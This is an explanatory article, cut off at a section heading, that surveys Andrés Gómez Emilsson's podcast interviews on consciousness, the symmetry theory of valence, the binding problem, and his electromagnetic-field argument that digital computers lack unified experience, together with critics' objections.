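# Andrés Gómez Emilsson's podcast interviews on consciousness, valence and digital minds

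## Who Andrés Gómez Emilsson is and what the interviews are about

Andrés Gómez Emilsson is a consciousness researcher and the director of research at the Qualia Research Institute (QRI), a small non-profit that tries to describe conscious experience mathematically. He has an undergraduate degree in symbolic systems, which combines computer science, philosophy and psychology, and a master's in computational psychology, both from Stanford, according to journalist Garrison Lovely's newsletter, Obsolete. He writes the blog Qualia Computing and founded QRI with Mike Johnson and Romeo Stevens. His title there has changed between director and co-director of research, and William Joy introduces him as its president in *Taking Phenomenology Seriously*. He told Joy that QRI is much smaller than people sometimes imagine, with about 30 contributors and a very small budget. QRI's stated aims are to reduce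 extreme suffering, raise people's everyday well-being and understand the extremes of pleasure.

### The interviews

Gómez Emilsson has made much of his public case in long podcast conversations. His list of appearances, posted on Qualia Computing (2018) and updated until October 2019, includes podcasts going back to January 2016. It also includes a May 2016 debate on the binding problem against Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who works on uploading minds to computers. The main interviews since 2019 are listed below, with full transcripts noted where they exist.

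- 23 May 2019: the Future of Life Institute's *On Consciousness, Qualia, and Meaning with Mike Johnson and Andrés Gómez Emilsson*. Lucas Perry questioned the two QRI founders on whether consciousness is real, whether computation is enough for it, and what makes experiences pleasant. Full transcript.
- 25 October 2019: *Andrés Gómez Emilsson on Solving Consciousness*, on Garrison Lovely's podcast The Most Interesting People I Know. The episode turns on one question, why people can't be happy all the time.
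- 16 January 2020: a second Future of Life Institute episode with Perry, about two hours long, with the philosopher David Pearce as the other guest. Its subject is personal identity and what different views of it mean for AI. Full transcript, edited for style.
- 30 January 2021: the Utilitarian Podcast's *The Future of Consciousness*, with Gus Docker, four and a quarter hours. The first hour is a talk on valence that Gómez Emilsson gave to psychedelics researchers at Imperial College London. Docker then put critical questions to him, including how anyone can rely on people's reports of their experiences.
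- 14 October 2021: Clearer Thinking's *Major and minor scales of consciousness*, with Spencer Greenberg, on how steeply pleasure and pain rise in intensity. Full transcript.
- 12 January 2023: Mu's *Andres Gomez Emilsson on Digital Sentience*, Perry's third interview with him, two hours and 38 minutes. The notes list binding, electromagnetic fields and whether current AI systems are conscious.
- 12 January 2023: Qualia Computing's *Symmetry in Qualia*, the blog post for a video interview with Justin Riddle, who runs a series on quantum consciousness. They discussed models of valence and psychedelic therapy.
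- 26 February 2025: Theories of Everything's *The Science of New States of Consciousness*, with Curt Jaimungal, 175 minutes, on psychedelics and the self as a series of experiences.
- Undated: the conversation with Joy, on method. He refers in it to a paper that he published in 2023, so it cannot be earlier than that. Full transcript.
- Undated: Rabbit Hole Research's *On Consciousness*, an hour and 47 minutes, on measuring states of consciousness, meditation and the ethics of conscious computers.
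- Undated: Michael Garfield's *Andrés Goméz Emilsson on Psychedelic Computer Science & The Mathematics of Consciousness*, episode 222 of the podcast Future Fossils.

More followed in 2025 and 2026, The Jim Rutt Show among them.

### The terms, and why binding is a puzzle

A few terms recur in nearly all of these interviews. Phenomenal consciousness is the fact that being in a state feels like something to the one in it. It is absent in dreamless sleep and returns on waking. Lewis (2026), in *The View From Inside*, cites the philosopher Thomas Nagel for the idea and gives examples of qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of a rose and the tang of a lemon. Valence is how good or bad an experience feels, positive for a hot bath after a cold walk and negative for a stubbed toe. Gómez Emilsson thinks there is a fact about the valence of any given state, and that pleasantness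 corresponds to a kind of symmetry in the experience.

Phenomenal binding is the joining of many contents into one experience. A woman having coffee with a friend sees the cup, smells the coffee and hears the friend's voice, all in a single experience. The boundary problem is to explain what makes each experience end where it does. Her friend, a metre away, is having a separate experience, although the same physical fields run through both heads and the space between them.

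Functionalism is the view that the right computation or causal organisation is enough for consciousness, whatever it runs on, just as a chess game is the same game on a wooden board, on a screen or by post. Gómez Emilsson likes to explain his disagreement with functionalists using a scheme from the cognitive scientist David Marr, as he does in Qualia Computing's transcript of the 2019 episode. Marr described an information-processing system at three levels: what inputs it turns into what outputs, the algorithm it uses, and the physical machinery that runs the algorithm. Functionalists look for consciousness at the first two levels, while Gómez Emilsson looks for it in the machinery.

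More exactly, he looks for it in a field. An electromagnetic field theory of consciousness identifies experience with the brain's electromagnetic field rather than with the firing of neurons as such. The field around a magnet, for example, fills the whole space without gaps, even though the iron filings it lines up on a sheet of paper are separate grains. Active brain cells also produce a weak field, which electrodes on the scalp can detect.

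The lack of gaps is appealing because a brain viewed as cells is full of them. It has tens of billions of neurons, each inside its own membrane and responding to signals from a small fraction of the others. The cells that respond to the colour of the cup are in a different place from those that respond to the voice across the table, and no single cell receives everything. The cells are like a stadium crowd in which each person holds up one coloured card. The cards form a picture for a camera overhead, but nobody in the crowd sees it, and the brain has nothing equivalent to the camera. A master neuron that collected all the signals would not help much, since it would receive only a train of pulses and would itself consist of separate molecules.

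Neuroscientists have accounts of how the brain coordinates its parts well enough for a hand to reach for the red cup and not the blue one. Many functionalists would say there is no further unity to explain, because contents belong together when the same system can use them together in speech, memory and action. Gómez Emilsson thinks such accounts leave out the single experience itself. He asked Joy what "glue" lets so many neurons contribute to it at once. He prefers to start with a world of fields, where everything is already connected, and ask what divides it into separate minds. He finds this question easier because topology, the mathematics of how shapes connect and close on themselves, offers candidates for the boundaries. His own candidate is a closed pocket in the electromagnetic field.

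### First-person reports as data

Gómez Emilsson builds his theories largely from what people say about their experiences. QRI's motto is "taking phenomenology seriously", and phenomenology is the study of experience as it appears to the person who has it. He gave Joy the example of a patient who sees a doctor about a strange pain in the leg. The doctor asks for a number from one to ten, and perhaps whether the pain is blunt, sharp or like pins and needles. He thinks this leaves out most of what the patient could report, such as whether the pain has fine spatial detail or pulses at a particular rate.

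QRI was therefore building a program that generates moving patterns from a mathematical model with adjustable settings. The patient would look at ten animations, pick the one most like the pain, and repeat until one matched. The patient's report would then be a set of numbers instead of an adjective. He hopes to use those numbers to design a treatment, such as a vibration at a frequency that disrupts the pattern. He had no trial results to give Joy, and he called the diagnostic benefit a guess.

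He treats reports from altered states in the same way. He complained that university researchers tend to give people on psychedelics a test already published for another condition, such as schizophrenia, because a published test is easy to justify. QRI prepares hundreds of images and small experiments, lets the person on the drug run through them, and builds a study around whatever looked strange. He pays particular attention to DMT, a very intense psychedelic, and to the jhanas, states of deep concentration in Buddhist meditation. He compared ordinary consciousness to matter at room temperature, LSD to looking at fire, and DMT to looking at superfluid helium.

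Colour is an example of how reports can be turned into mathematics. Experimenters ask people whether two shades look the same or different. The smallest difference people can detect is a "just noticeable difference", and the number of these steps between two shades serves as the distance between them. Measured this way, colours form a space with three dimensions, which run from white to black, blue to yellow, and red to green. Colour scientists treat this geometry as an approximation. Gómez Emilsson also defines two qualia as belonging to the same category if a path of just noticeable differences connects them. Red and green meet this definition, but nobody knows of a path from red to the smell of cinnamon.

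Smell is harder to map than colour. He said that an ordinary geometric map of it would need at least 300 dimensions and would still fail, because adding one scent changes the distances between others. When only vanilla and pine are mixed, the smell flickers between them, and a small change in the proportions is obvious. Adding some musk merges them into a steady blend in which the proportions hardly matter, as if the space of smells were curved around the musk. The scent result was QRI's own and was unpublished when he described it, whereas the colour result rests on generations of laboratory work.

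Gómez Emilsson also drew on pain scales. On Clearer Thinking, he cited Justin Schmidt, an entomologist who let insects sting him and rated the pain from one to four. By Gómez Emilsson's account, Schmidt knew what ten bee stings close together felt like, judged one harvester ant sting equally painful, and took each point on his scale to mean a tenfold increase.

Joy opened with an old reason psychologists have to be wary of such evidence. Around 1900 Edward Titchener trained observers at Cornell to break their experiences down into elementary sensations. Observers at other laboratories reported different elements, and some reported thoughts without imagery, which Titchener's observers never did. Nobody could show who was right. Within a few decades most of the field had turned to behaviour, which outsiders can check. Lewis says more generally that people find their own perceptions compelling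 and do not accept how unreliable their minds often are.

Gómez Emilsson replied to Joy that experience contains much detailed structure that people lack the words, culture and rigour to use. He said QRI is making "a big bet that this information is not nonsense". The strength of that bet depends on the kind of report. Psychologists never stopped asking people whether two shades or two tones differ, because people give consistent answers from one session to the next. Matching a pain to an animation is closer to that task than to what Titchener's observers did, and a vibration that stopped the pain would be an independent check on the report.

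Reports from DMT are much less reliable. He told Joy that people in some DMT states can look at any map and almost instantly see it coloured with only four colours, with no two neighbouring countries the same colour, which is a hard problem. An experimenter could test this by having the person write the colours down. Without such a test, the report could equally mean that the drug only makes people feel certain the colouring is right.

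Observers may also learn what to see. Gómez Emilsson raised this risk himself about Buddhism, saying that people who have spent years in monasteries overlearn the traditional maps of meditation and take them as received truth. The same could happen to people who know QRI's theory that harmony feels good and dissonance feels bad before they report on a state, and such learning is one explanation of what went wrong in Titchener's day. Greenberg suggested getting around the problem, at least for pain, by having volunteers choose between three minutes of a weak electric shock and one minute of a shock three times as strong. Gómez Emilsson said the results would be useful evidence but might not fully settle the question, since people will sometimes choose a longer pain if it ends mildly. That is a fair point about choices, but memory could distort ratings in the same way.

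The method does not require his metaphysics, as he said when Joy asked. A researcher who thinks a shade of consciousness is an algorithm can use the same reports to look for a program, while Gómez Emilsson would look for a physical object described by equations. He expects the physics approach to be faster, but a reader can accept the reports as evidence and still reject what he says about computers.

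### Why it matters for AI

Gómez Emilsson says that computers have no unified experience. The first reason he lists in *Costs of Embodiment* is that digital computation does not seem able to solve the binding or boundary problem. If he is right, a digital computer cannot suffer, however capable it is, and nobody could wrong a chatbot by mistreating it. A copy of a human mind on a digital computer would have no experience, and a future full of software that seemed content would contain no happiness. If he is wrong and people act on his view, they could cause suffering on a very large scale, since software is easy to copy.

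Anil Seth, Ned Block and Giulio Tononi defended a similar conclusion in *Nature* in 2026, writing that "silicon-based AI is unlikely to be or become conscious" and that researchers should take this as their default. Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, objects that they draw too sharp a line between intelligence and consciousness, because they define intelligence so broadly that it includes any ability a cognitive scientist can measure. Gómez Emilsson is more specific than the *Nature* piece about what computers lack, so evidence could more easily count against his view. The notes to the Mu episode list experiments to test whether the field of a human brain forms a single connected structure. If it does not, the difference he proposes between brains and computers disappears, and the puzzle about binding remains.

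## 2019 to 2021: pleasure and suffering as symmetry

In his interviews from 2019 to 2021, Gómez Emilsson repeatedly discussed the hypothesis that an experience feels good to the extent that it is symmetrical. He and Mike Johnson, then QRI's executive director, explained it to Lucas Perry on the Future of Life Institute podcast, and Spencer Greenberg later questioned Gómez Emilsson about it on Clearer Thinking.

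### What the theory claims

Johnson thinks the usual explanations of pleasure are incomplete. He told Perry that there are counterexamples to explaining it by dopamine, by the brain's pleasure centres or by getting what one wants. Gómez Emilsson gave Greenberg the counterexample of opioids, which cause euphoria when injected into a few particular parts of the brain but not elsewhere, and feel unpleasant in some places. Calling the parts that respond with euphoria "pleasure centres" doesn't explain why they do.

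He also pointed Perry to sensations that evolution could not have prepared anyone for. A scream is unpleasant because it warns of danger. The screech of San Francisco Bay Area trains is also horrible, even though it is outside the range of the human voice and our ancestors never heard it. He took this as a hint that the pattern of an experience can make it good or bad, regardless of what it means to the person. It is only a hint, because ears that evolved to react to screams might also react to similar sounds.

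The theory has three steps. The first is that every experience has an exact structure, so some mathematical object could represent it completely. Johnson took the goal of finding such an object from integrated information theory, Giulio Tononi's mathematical theory of consciousness, but did not adopt its equations. The second step, valence realism, is that how good the experience feels must be one of the object's properties, since the object represents everything about the experience. The third is that this property is symmetry, in the mathematical sense that some change leaves the object the same, as a quarter turn does with a square. Someone could accept the first two steps and pick a different property. The main argument for symmetry is that it is simple and seems to fit experiences such as music and deep meditation.

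Johnson proposed the theory in *Principia Qualia* (2016), as the Qualia Research Institute's *Quantifying Bliss* acknowledges in a note. Gómez Emilsson wrote in 2021 that he was very sceptical at first, and that it took about three years of thought, meditation and "exotic high-energy experiences" to convince him.

### Measuring harmony in a brain

Nobody can yet write down the mathematical object for any experience, so a test has to use a substitute that a scanner can measure. Gómez Emilsson proposed one in a talk on 7 June 2017. He posted the summary, Qualia Computing's *Quantifying Bliss* (2017), as soon as he could, to put his predictions on record before anyone ran the experiment.

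He started from the work of the neuroscientist Selen Atasoy. A violin string held at both ends can vibrate only in certain patterns, called harmonics. Atasoy's method maps the brain's long nerve fibres, computes which standing waves that wiring would support, and describes brain activity as a mixture of them. In one of the slowest waves, activity alternates between the left and right hemispheres. The data come from functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen and is far too slow to measure the faster waves directly. Gómez Emilsson compared inferring the waves from these data to working out how a string is vibrating from a few snapshots of its shadow each second.

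In *Quantifying Bliss*, Gómez Emilsson turns this mixture into a measure of valence, the "consonance-dissonance-noise signature". Noise is the activity that the harmonics cannot explain. To measure dissonance, he compares the harmonics in pairs. Two musical notes that are very close in pitch beat against each other and sound rough, and he treats two brain harmonics within a certain distance, the critical band, as dissonant in the same way. The amount of dissonance depends on the power of the weaker harmonic. Consonance is what remains after subtracting the dissonance from all the interactions that could have occurred.

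To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose a hypothetical brain has three harmonics, at 10, 11 and 20 cycles per second (hertz), with powers of 4, 3 and 2, plus 1 unit of unexplained activity. Suppose also that the critical band is 3 hertz, and that any two harmonics within 3 hertz of each other are wholly dissonant.

| Pair | Gap | Power of the weaker one | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 11 hertz | 1 hertz | 3 | dissonance |
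| 10 and 20 hertz | 10 hertz | 2 | consonance |
| 11 and 20 hertz | 9 hertz | 2 | consonance |

This brain has a consonance of 4, a dissonance of 3 and a noise of 1. Scientific American's *Why We Need to Study Consciousness* describes valence as a weighted sum of the three. With illustrative weights of plus one, minus one and zero, the brain scores 4 − 3 = 1, which is barely pleasant. If the middle harmonic moves from 11 to 15 hertz, no two harmonics are within 3 hertz of each other, and the score rises to 7. Halving all the powers would then lower the score to 3.5, a milder pleasure. The actual proposal also compares the harmonics' spatial patterns and keeps a separate spectrum for each component.

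The theory predicts that the drug MDMA will produce strong consonance at high frequencies, with little dissonance or noise. Common antidepressants, and even aspirin, should reduce both consonance and dissonance and add noise, which he links to blunted feeling. People with more energy in the consonant part should feel more euphoric, and those with more in the dissonant part should feel worse. The *Scientific American* article adds that stimulating the vagus nerve, which links the brain to the rest of the body, should feel better when done in time with harmonious music. Its author had spent that summer as an intern at QRI, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *searching for a mathematical model of consciousness* (2019).

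Energy sets how intense a feeling is. Gómez Emilsson told Greenberg that pleasure and pain have a long tail of extreme cases, and that ordinary pain ratings behave like Schmidt's scale for insect stings, with each point multiplying the intensity. He also cited a scale for cluster headaches on which a ten is ten times as intense as a five. He compared bursts of firing in the nervous system to avalanches, most of which are small and a few enormous. If he is right, preventing the worst 1% of bad experiences might remove about 90% of suffering. The avalanche comparison is weaker evidence than the pain scales, because a burst a thousand times larger need not feel a thousand times worse.

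He also suggested why evolution would tie feeling to symmetry. A dented metal sphere rings differently from a perfect one, so an animal could detect damage quickly by checking its own resonances. A listener to the Utilitarian Podcast inferred from this idea that people should notice a pain on one side of the body sooner than the same pain on both sides, which could be tested.

### The 2019 argument against functionalism

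The theory puts valence in the brain's physical activity, so it conflicts with functionalism, and Perry spent much of the 2019 episode arguing the functionalist's side. His guests' main argument was that there is no objective fact about which algorithm a physical system is running. Johnson gave the example of shaking a bag of popcorn. The kernels pass through a long series of states, which someone could interpret as the steps of a brain in agony. He said functionalism gives no way to determine whether shaking the bag tortured anyone.

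A functionalist can answer that running an algorithm includes what the system would have done with different inputs, and a bag of popcorn would fail that test. Gómez Emilsson anticipated this reply. He imagined a machine that runs the same algorithms as the brain of a person eating ice cream in a park. At one moment, the brain's activity corresponds to a metal ball rolling through the machine in a straight line, touching nothing. Someone could break much of the machine without changing the ball's path, but if it matters what the machine would have done with different inputs, the damage could change or end the experience. The functionalist must also say how much of the machine counts. Some functionalists would accept that damaging unused parts could change the experience, odd as that is, because it changes what the machine can do.

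The guests had no finished alternative in 2019. Physics was a more definite place to look for the boundary of an experience, but they had not yet found it there. Johnson said whether electrons, quarks or electromagnetic fields contribute to consciousness was "an unanswered question".

Perry objected on grounds of simplicity, asking why they would add a spooky extra property to the world if information processing explains what people do and say. Johnson replied that static, lightning and magnets once seemed separate, and that treating electromagnetism as real tied them together. He argued that if three equations about consciousness could replace ten terabytes of description, that would suggest a real underlying structure. This is a fair standard, but it makes the case for realism depend on predictions that QRI had not yet tested.

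Perry also raised a view he attributed to the writer Brian Tomasik, that pain feels bad only because a learning algorithm in the brain evaluates it that way. Gómez Emilsson answered that liking, wanting and learning can occur separately. He imagined giving a student an opioid-blocking drug on her graduation day. She would get exactly what she wanted, but the day would feel meaningless. The example separates pleasure from achieving a goal, but the drug also changes the brain's processing, so a functionalist can explain the result too.

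In 2021 Greenberg gave him another argument. If pleasure were the reward in a learning algorithm, halving every reward would halve the pleasure, yet the algorithm would learn the same behaviour. Greenberg thought any change that kept the rewards in the same order would also leave the behaviour unchanged. That is true when the outcomes are known in advance but not for gambles, where the size of a reward matters as well as its rank. His point about halving is still correct, and it is a problem for anyone who infers the intensity of pleasure directly from the size of a reward.

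### What it meant for AI alignment

Johnson divided AI safety into three problems. The technical one is to build a self-improving system that stays predictable, and the political one is to get people to use a safe design. QRI worked mainly on what he called the philosophical problem, which is to decide what the effort is for.

Johnson's most distinctive suggestion was the "unity of value thesis", which says that ice cream, a just society and time with a loved one might all be valuable because they feel good. If so, an AI would have a simpler target. Many AI safety researchers instead hold that human values are complex and fragile, so an AI that got most of them right but left out freedom, say, could still create a future nobody would want. Johnson supported his thesis by saying that chocolate and religious experience activate the same brain regions. That is thin evidence, since one region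 can take part in many different states. Even if everything people value feels good, they may value some of it for other reasons.

Perry asked whether this ends with the universe turned into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Johnson said he was a fan of continuity and disliked big unilateral moves. Gómez Emilsson wanted to keep options open until people understood consciousness better, which he said would take "a cosmic level of coordination". Johnson also worried about copying human minds onto computers, because it might be hard to go back if the copies had no experience and most of society had already switched. He imagined compilers, the programs that turn code into machine instructions, one day optimising for the valence of a computation as well as its speed.

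### Happiness and pure replicators

The notes to Most Interesting People's *Andrés Gómez Emilsson on solving consciousness and being happy all the time* (2019) list the hedonic treadmill, the tendency of people to drift back to their usual mood after good or bad events, and "wireheading done right and wrong". Wireheading means stimulating the brain's pleasure systems directly. According to the notes, electrical stimulation does not produce tolerance as drugs do. No transcript is available, but Gómez Emilsson partly explains why happiness fades in *Quantifying Bliss*, where he describes boredom as an "anti-symmetry" mechanism that stops people getting stuck in shallow pleasures.

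The Utilitarian Podcast episode is about what happens to happiness over much longer periods. Its notes end with a world view built on a conflict between consciousness and "pure replicators". Again there is no transcript, but *The Universal Plot* (Gómez-Emilsson, 2017) defines a pure replicator as an intelligence that does not care how its own or anyone else's conscious states feel. It puts all its resources into surviving and reproducing and none into making the world better, so it may outcompete minds that try to improve the world.

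He writes that genes are presumably pure replicators already. Minds that love and philosophise happened to be useful to them, but digital and genetic technology is changing what succeeds. In his optimistic scenario, which he takes from the philosopher David Pearce, parents choose genes for happier children and each generation feels better than the last. In the pessimistic one, only bad experiences turn out to be useful for survival, and they spread everywhere. He sees some hope in how much of the economy sells pleasant experiences, and in the large number of altruists willing to cooperate.

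The argument rests on more than a theory of valence. Two of its seven assumptions are that natural selection works at every level and that all conscious beings are in some sense one consciousness, although he says it is enough that people can experience this as true. He told Perry that a single selfish person would do very well in a society of people who all identified with everyone. He said that consciousness can flourish in the long run only by replicating, so the aim is a stable balance. His case is weakest where it treats concern for others as purely a disadvantage, because animals and people who cooperate often outcompete those who do not.

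### Objections to the symmetry theory

Greenberg pointed out that a pure tone, about as symmetrical as a sound can be, is slightly annoying. Gómez Emilsson replied that the annoyance comes from boredom, which probably involves dissonance elsewhere in the brain, and that one tone cannot carry much energy anyway. He gave a similar answer about pleasant experiences that seem asymmetrical. Working on a physics problem is confusing, which is unpleasant in itself, but the experience as a whole can still be good with hot chocolate and a comfortable chair. These replies are consistent with the theory, but similar replies could explain away any counterexample. To prevent this, someone would have to measure the brain's harmonics before asking how the person feels.

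Research on music raises a more specific problem. Besides roughness, scientists study harmonicity, the degree to which a sound's frequencies are whole-number multiples of one base frequency. *Simultaneous Consonance in Music Perception and Composition*, a review, finds good support for the idea that roughness, harmonicity and culture all influence consonance. But *The pleasantness of sensory dissonance is mediated by musical style and expertise* describes studies by McDermott and colleagues in which listeners' liking for harmonicity predicted their preference for consonant chords, while their dislike of beating did not. *Embodied Responses to Harmony and (Poly)Rhythm* reports that the Tsimané, an Amazonian people, disliked roughness yet showed no preference for consonance.

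Gómez Emilsson's signature relies on beating. In the invented example, harmonics at 10, 15 and 20 hertz score 7, and moving the middle one to 16.3 hertz leaves the score unchanged. But the first combination repeats every fifth of a second and the second only every ten seconds, so the first has far more of the symmetry over time that, according to the theory, feels good. The simple version of the measure can therefore miss the symmetry it is meant to track. Johnson's point is that only harmony inside the brain counts, not harmony in the sound that reaches the ears. This defends the theory against the findings about listeners but does not fix the problem with the measure.

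The sharpest criticism came in 2021, when Johnson posted a short introduction to the theory online and wrote that QRI had "a full empirical theory of suffering". A doctoral student in neuroscience replied that she knew of no evidence for it. She could not see why dissonance between brain areas should hurt, and noted that a lack of synchrony can be useful, such as for keeping similar memories apart. She proposed scanning people while they do things that make them feel bad or peaceful, to see whether the signature changes.

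Johnson answered that, under the theory, dissonance is suffering itself rather than a cause of it. This identity makes the theory easier to refute but gives no reason to believe it. He said that scalp recordings could not locate brain activity precisely enough, and the student conceded that she did not know enough about that analysis to judge. Her main complaint was still valid because QRI had no results to show her. Johnson said the algorithm still needed checking on audio samples before anyone applied it to brains with much confidence.

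In the discussion, Gómez Emilsson made a prediction that would distinguish his theory from its rivals. Strong harmonic patterns across the brain should feel good even when the pleasure centres are suppressed, and activating those centres should not feel good when the harmony is blocked. An experiment that found the opposite would be strong evidence against his theory.

### Tests up to 2026

No published experiment up to 2026 appears to have computed the signature from brain scans and compared it with how people said they felt. In 2021 Johnson called early results "fairly promising" and hoped to submit a paper within six months. That October Gómez Emilsson told Greenberg that QRI was analysing other laboratories' scans of people on MDMA and on 5-MeO-DMT, a powerful psychedelic.

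When Greenberg asked for the best existing evidence, he gave the example of heart coherence, in which heartbeat, breathing and other bodily rhythms synchronize in a regular ratio, such as six heartbeats to a breath. He said such states tend to be very pleasant and that anxiety disrupts them. But slow, regular breathing also calms people in other ways, so the link doesn't show that symmetry is the cause.

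Brain harmonics themselves have better support. *Connectome harmonic decomposition of human brain dynamics reveals a landscape of consciousness* reports a harmonic pattern shared by people who had lost consciousness through anaesthesia or severe brain injury, and the opposite pattern in people given ketamine or LSD. The harmonics therefore carry information about a person's state of consciousness, but the finding does not show that consonance among them feels good.

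Other mathematical theories of valence have appeared. *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* (2026) identifies valence with how fast a system's internal signals are changing the scale of its Jacobian, a table of how strongly the system's parts respond to small changes. Language models have no valence on this account either, though for a different reason from Gómez Emilsson's. The two theories seem to differ on steady states. If a meditator's brain settled into a harmonious pattern and stayed there, the symmetry theory predicts lasting bliss, whereas a theory based on change suggests the feeling should fade.

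## 2022 to 2024: binding, electromagnetic fields and digital computers

In 2019 Gómez Emilsson and Johnson could not say where in physics one experience stops and another begins. By June 2022 Gómez Emilsson had a possible answer, and in *Digital Sentience Requires Solving the Boundary Problem* (2022) he used it to argue that no current AI system has more than trivial consciousness. Lucas Perry interviewed him about this argument on the podcast Mu in January 2023. No transcript is available, but Perry's notes list the topics minute by minute, and the first hour covers mostly the same points as the essay.

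Two other interviews touch on the idea. Justin Riddle, a neuroscientist who works on electrical brain stimulation, spent several minutes of his January 2023 interview on "consciousness as topological segmentation". In his description, which Qualia Computing reprints, he summarizes the idea as a unified field of experience "pinched off into individuals". Garfield lists the 2022 essay among the works mentioned in Future Fossils 222, and introduces the episode as partly about the ethics of creating conscious computers.

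### The argument against digital consciousness

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A moment of experience is unified. It contains many things at once and leaves others out.
2. Whatever unifies an experience has to stop somewhere, at a real boundary. The boundary must be the same for every observer, and it must be able to cause things.
3. The parts of a running program have no such boundary.
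4. So running a program does not produce a unified experience.

Gómez Emilsson assumes that consciousness is present throughout the physical world, so a chip would still contain fragments of it, which he calls "mind dust". He denies only that these fragments combine into a mind.

He accepts that the program matters too. Perry's notes list the Chinese room, John Searle's thought experiment about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language. In the most extreme version, the rules are a table that pairs every possible question with an answer. Gómez Emilsson says such a table has no inner state and so cannot be conscious, and he expects most believers in digital consciousness to agree. But he thinks the physics of the machine rules out far more than the program does.

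In a 2024 essay on what he calls the costs of embodiment, Gómez Emilsson argued that an experience must have a sharp boundary. This is less clear than the claim that people see and hear things together, which hardly anyone disputes. He reasoned that if a sound belongs to the same experience as a smell, and the smell to the same experience as a colour, then the sound and the colour also belong together, so nothing can be partly in an experience. The argument assumes that sharing an experience is like being in the same room. If it is more like being within earshot, the first and last items in a chain may not share an experience, and the argument fails.

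In *Abandoning functionalism*, his QRI colleague Alfredo Parra points out how much people lose when binding breaks down. People with simultanagnosia, for example, cannot perceive more than one object at a time. This shows that binding is useful, but the condition follows damage to particular parts of the brain, so it also fits theories that explain binding by what neurons do.

The requirement that every observer agree on the boundary grew out of the 2019 argument about the bag of popcorn. A commenter on Parra's essay answered with a point from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Someone could interpret a waterfall as choosing good chess moves, but the rules for interpreting it would have to compute the moves, and would do so just as well without the waterfall. This gives a fairly objective way to tell real computations from imaginary ones, but it does not settle where one computation ends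 and the next begins.

Gómez Emilsson and the researcher Chris Percy used this gap in a 2022 thought experiment, which Gómez Emilsson describes again in *How Mind Dust Becomes More Than Mind Dust*. A computer works by water flowing through pipes and gates. Someone slides a thin sheet down the middle of every pipe and gate, leaving two thinner computers that run the same program side by side. If the program was conscious, there now seem to be two minds, although nobody added water or changed a step of the program. A functionalist can accept the second mind, because one half could now leak without affecting the other. But then the number of minds depends on the sheet, which doesn't change what the program does.

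The requirement that the boundary have causal effects is the easiest to defend. People talk about their experiences, so experiences presumably affect what they say. Evolution also can't select for something that makes no difference to behaviour. Functionalists agree, and would add that computations have causal effects too.

The third premise depends on how engineers build computers. They design chips so that each step depends only on the few signals wired into it, and they suppress everything else as noise. Chips do have electromagnetic fields, and a transistor switches on because an electric field opens a channel for current. But Gómez Emilsson argues that even if a processor's fields formed closed pockets, the pockets would not affect the program's next step.

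That is a fair description of the hardware, but people might conclude too much from it. On his theory, every closed pocket has its own point of view. If chips contain pockets, a data centre might contain a huge number of brief experiences unrelated to the text on the screen. A chatbot's complaint of pain would then not be evidence of pain, but the theory would still allow that something in the data centre feels pain.

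### Pockets in the electromagnetic field

A continuous field seems to bind too much, since the brain's field does not end at the skull. Some electromagnetic field theorists answer that the field weakens quickly with distance. Gómez Emilsson and Percy object in *Don’t forget the boundary problem!* (2023) that a field that fades gradually has no edge. They also ask why a person has one experience instead of many, when the brain contains many strong local fields.

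Their paper appeared in *Frontiers in Human Neuroscience* as a hypothesis and theory article. Percy reviewed the literature and divided the boundary problem into five questions, and Gómez Emilsson contributed the solution. The questions are why an experience has a hard edge, why it is not smaller than a person, why it is not larger, why it is private, and how separate moments come to feel like one continuous life.

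Gómez Emilsson's proposed solution is topological segmentation. He thinks the brain's electromagnetic field can close off parts of itself, much as a long balloon can be twisted into separate chambers while remaining one piece of rubber. Physicists picture a field as lines, like those that iron filings trace around a magnet. In a closed pocket, the lines loop back on themselves and enclose part of the field. The authors say that while the pocket lasts, energy in the same range of frequencies cannot cross its boundary, although sound or X-rays can. They imagine a pocket a few centimetres across that lasts for a few milliseconds.

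They argue that such a pocket would meet each requirement. Its boundary is hard, because a loop either closes or does not. The boundary is the same for every observer, because relativity stretches space and time but does not tear them. The pocket can also have effects, because a field acts back on the particles that produce it. They compare this to a traffic jam, which consists only of cars but limits how fast each car can go. On the sun, twisted magnetic structures release enough energy to throw huge clouds of hot gas into space. There is evidence that the brain's electric fields weakly influence when neurons fire.

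The authors accept that there may be billions of other pockets, larger and smaller, each with a rudimentary experience. To explain why people still experience life at the scale of a person, they suggest that only one pocket at a time encloses the activity of the brain's immediate memory. Each new pocket inherits some of the recent past, which creates the sense of a continuous self, while the other pockets vanish without a trace. Two people's pockets might in principle merge, a possibility Perry also raised on Mu, but the authors think this would create a new subject instead of letting one person read another's mind.

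This account relies heavily on memory. Topology explains the pockets' boundaries, but a pocket counts as a person because of the job it does in the brain, which is the kind of explanation a functionalist would give.

Relativity is also a weaker reason to prefer topology than the authors suggest. Observers in relative motion disagree about whether events in different places happen at the same time, so a theory that binds neurons by exactly simultaneous firing would give different answers to different observers. But for two neurons ten centimetres apart and an observer walking past at a metre per second, the disagreement is about a billionth of a billionth of a second, while brain rhythms take milliseconds. The authors acknowledge that a theory can avoid the problem by tolerating small differences in timing, though it then has to justify how large a difference it allows.

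Field lines also depend on the observer's motion. A charge at rest has only an electric field, but someone moving past it would measure a magnetic field too. A pocket therefore needs a definition that does not depend on the observer, and closed lines alone do not provide one. Gómez Emilsson later acknowledged a related problem in *How Mind Dust Becomes More Than Mind Dust*. If a pocket's boundary is drawn wherever a field reaches a chosen value, choosing another value moves the boundary without any physical change. He now wants to use quantities such as winding numbers, which count how many times the field's direction makes a full turn along a path around a point. These are whole numbers, so small disturbances do not change them.

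A more basic difficulty is that closed field lines don't form a barrier. Electromagnetic fields of ordinary strength pass through one another, as two torch beams do when they cross. The paper cites physicists who have made knots out of light, but light has a wavelength of less than a thousandth of a millimetre, and the brain's rhythms are far slower. An electromagnetic wave at 40 cycles per second is about 7,500 kilometres long in empty space and still hundreds of metres long in brain tissue, so a skull cannot trap it. Slower-moving waves, such as waves of activity passing from neuron to neuron, do fit inside a brain. But they travel through a network of cells, and the theory starts from the premise that cells are too separate to bind anything.

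### How to test it

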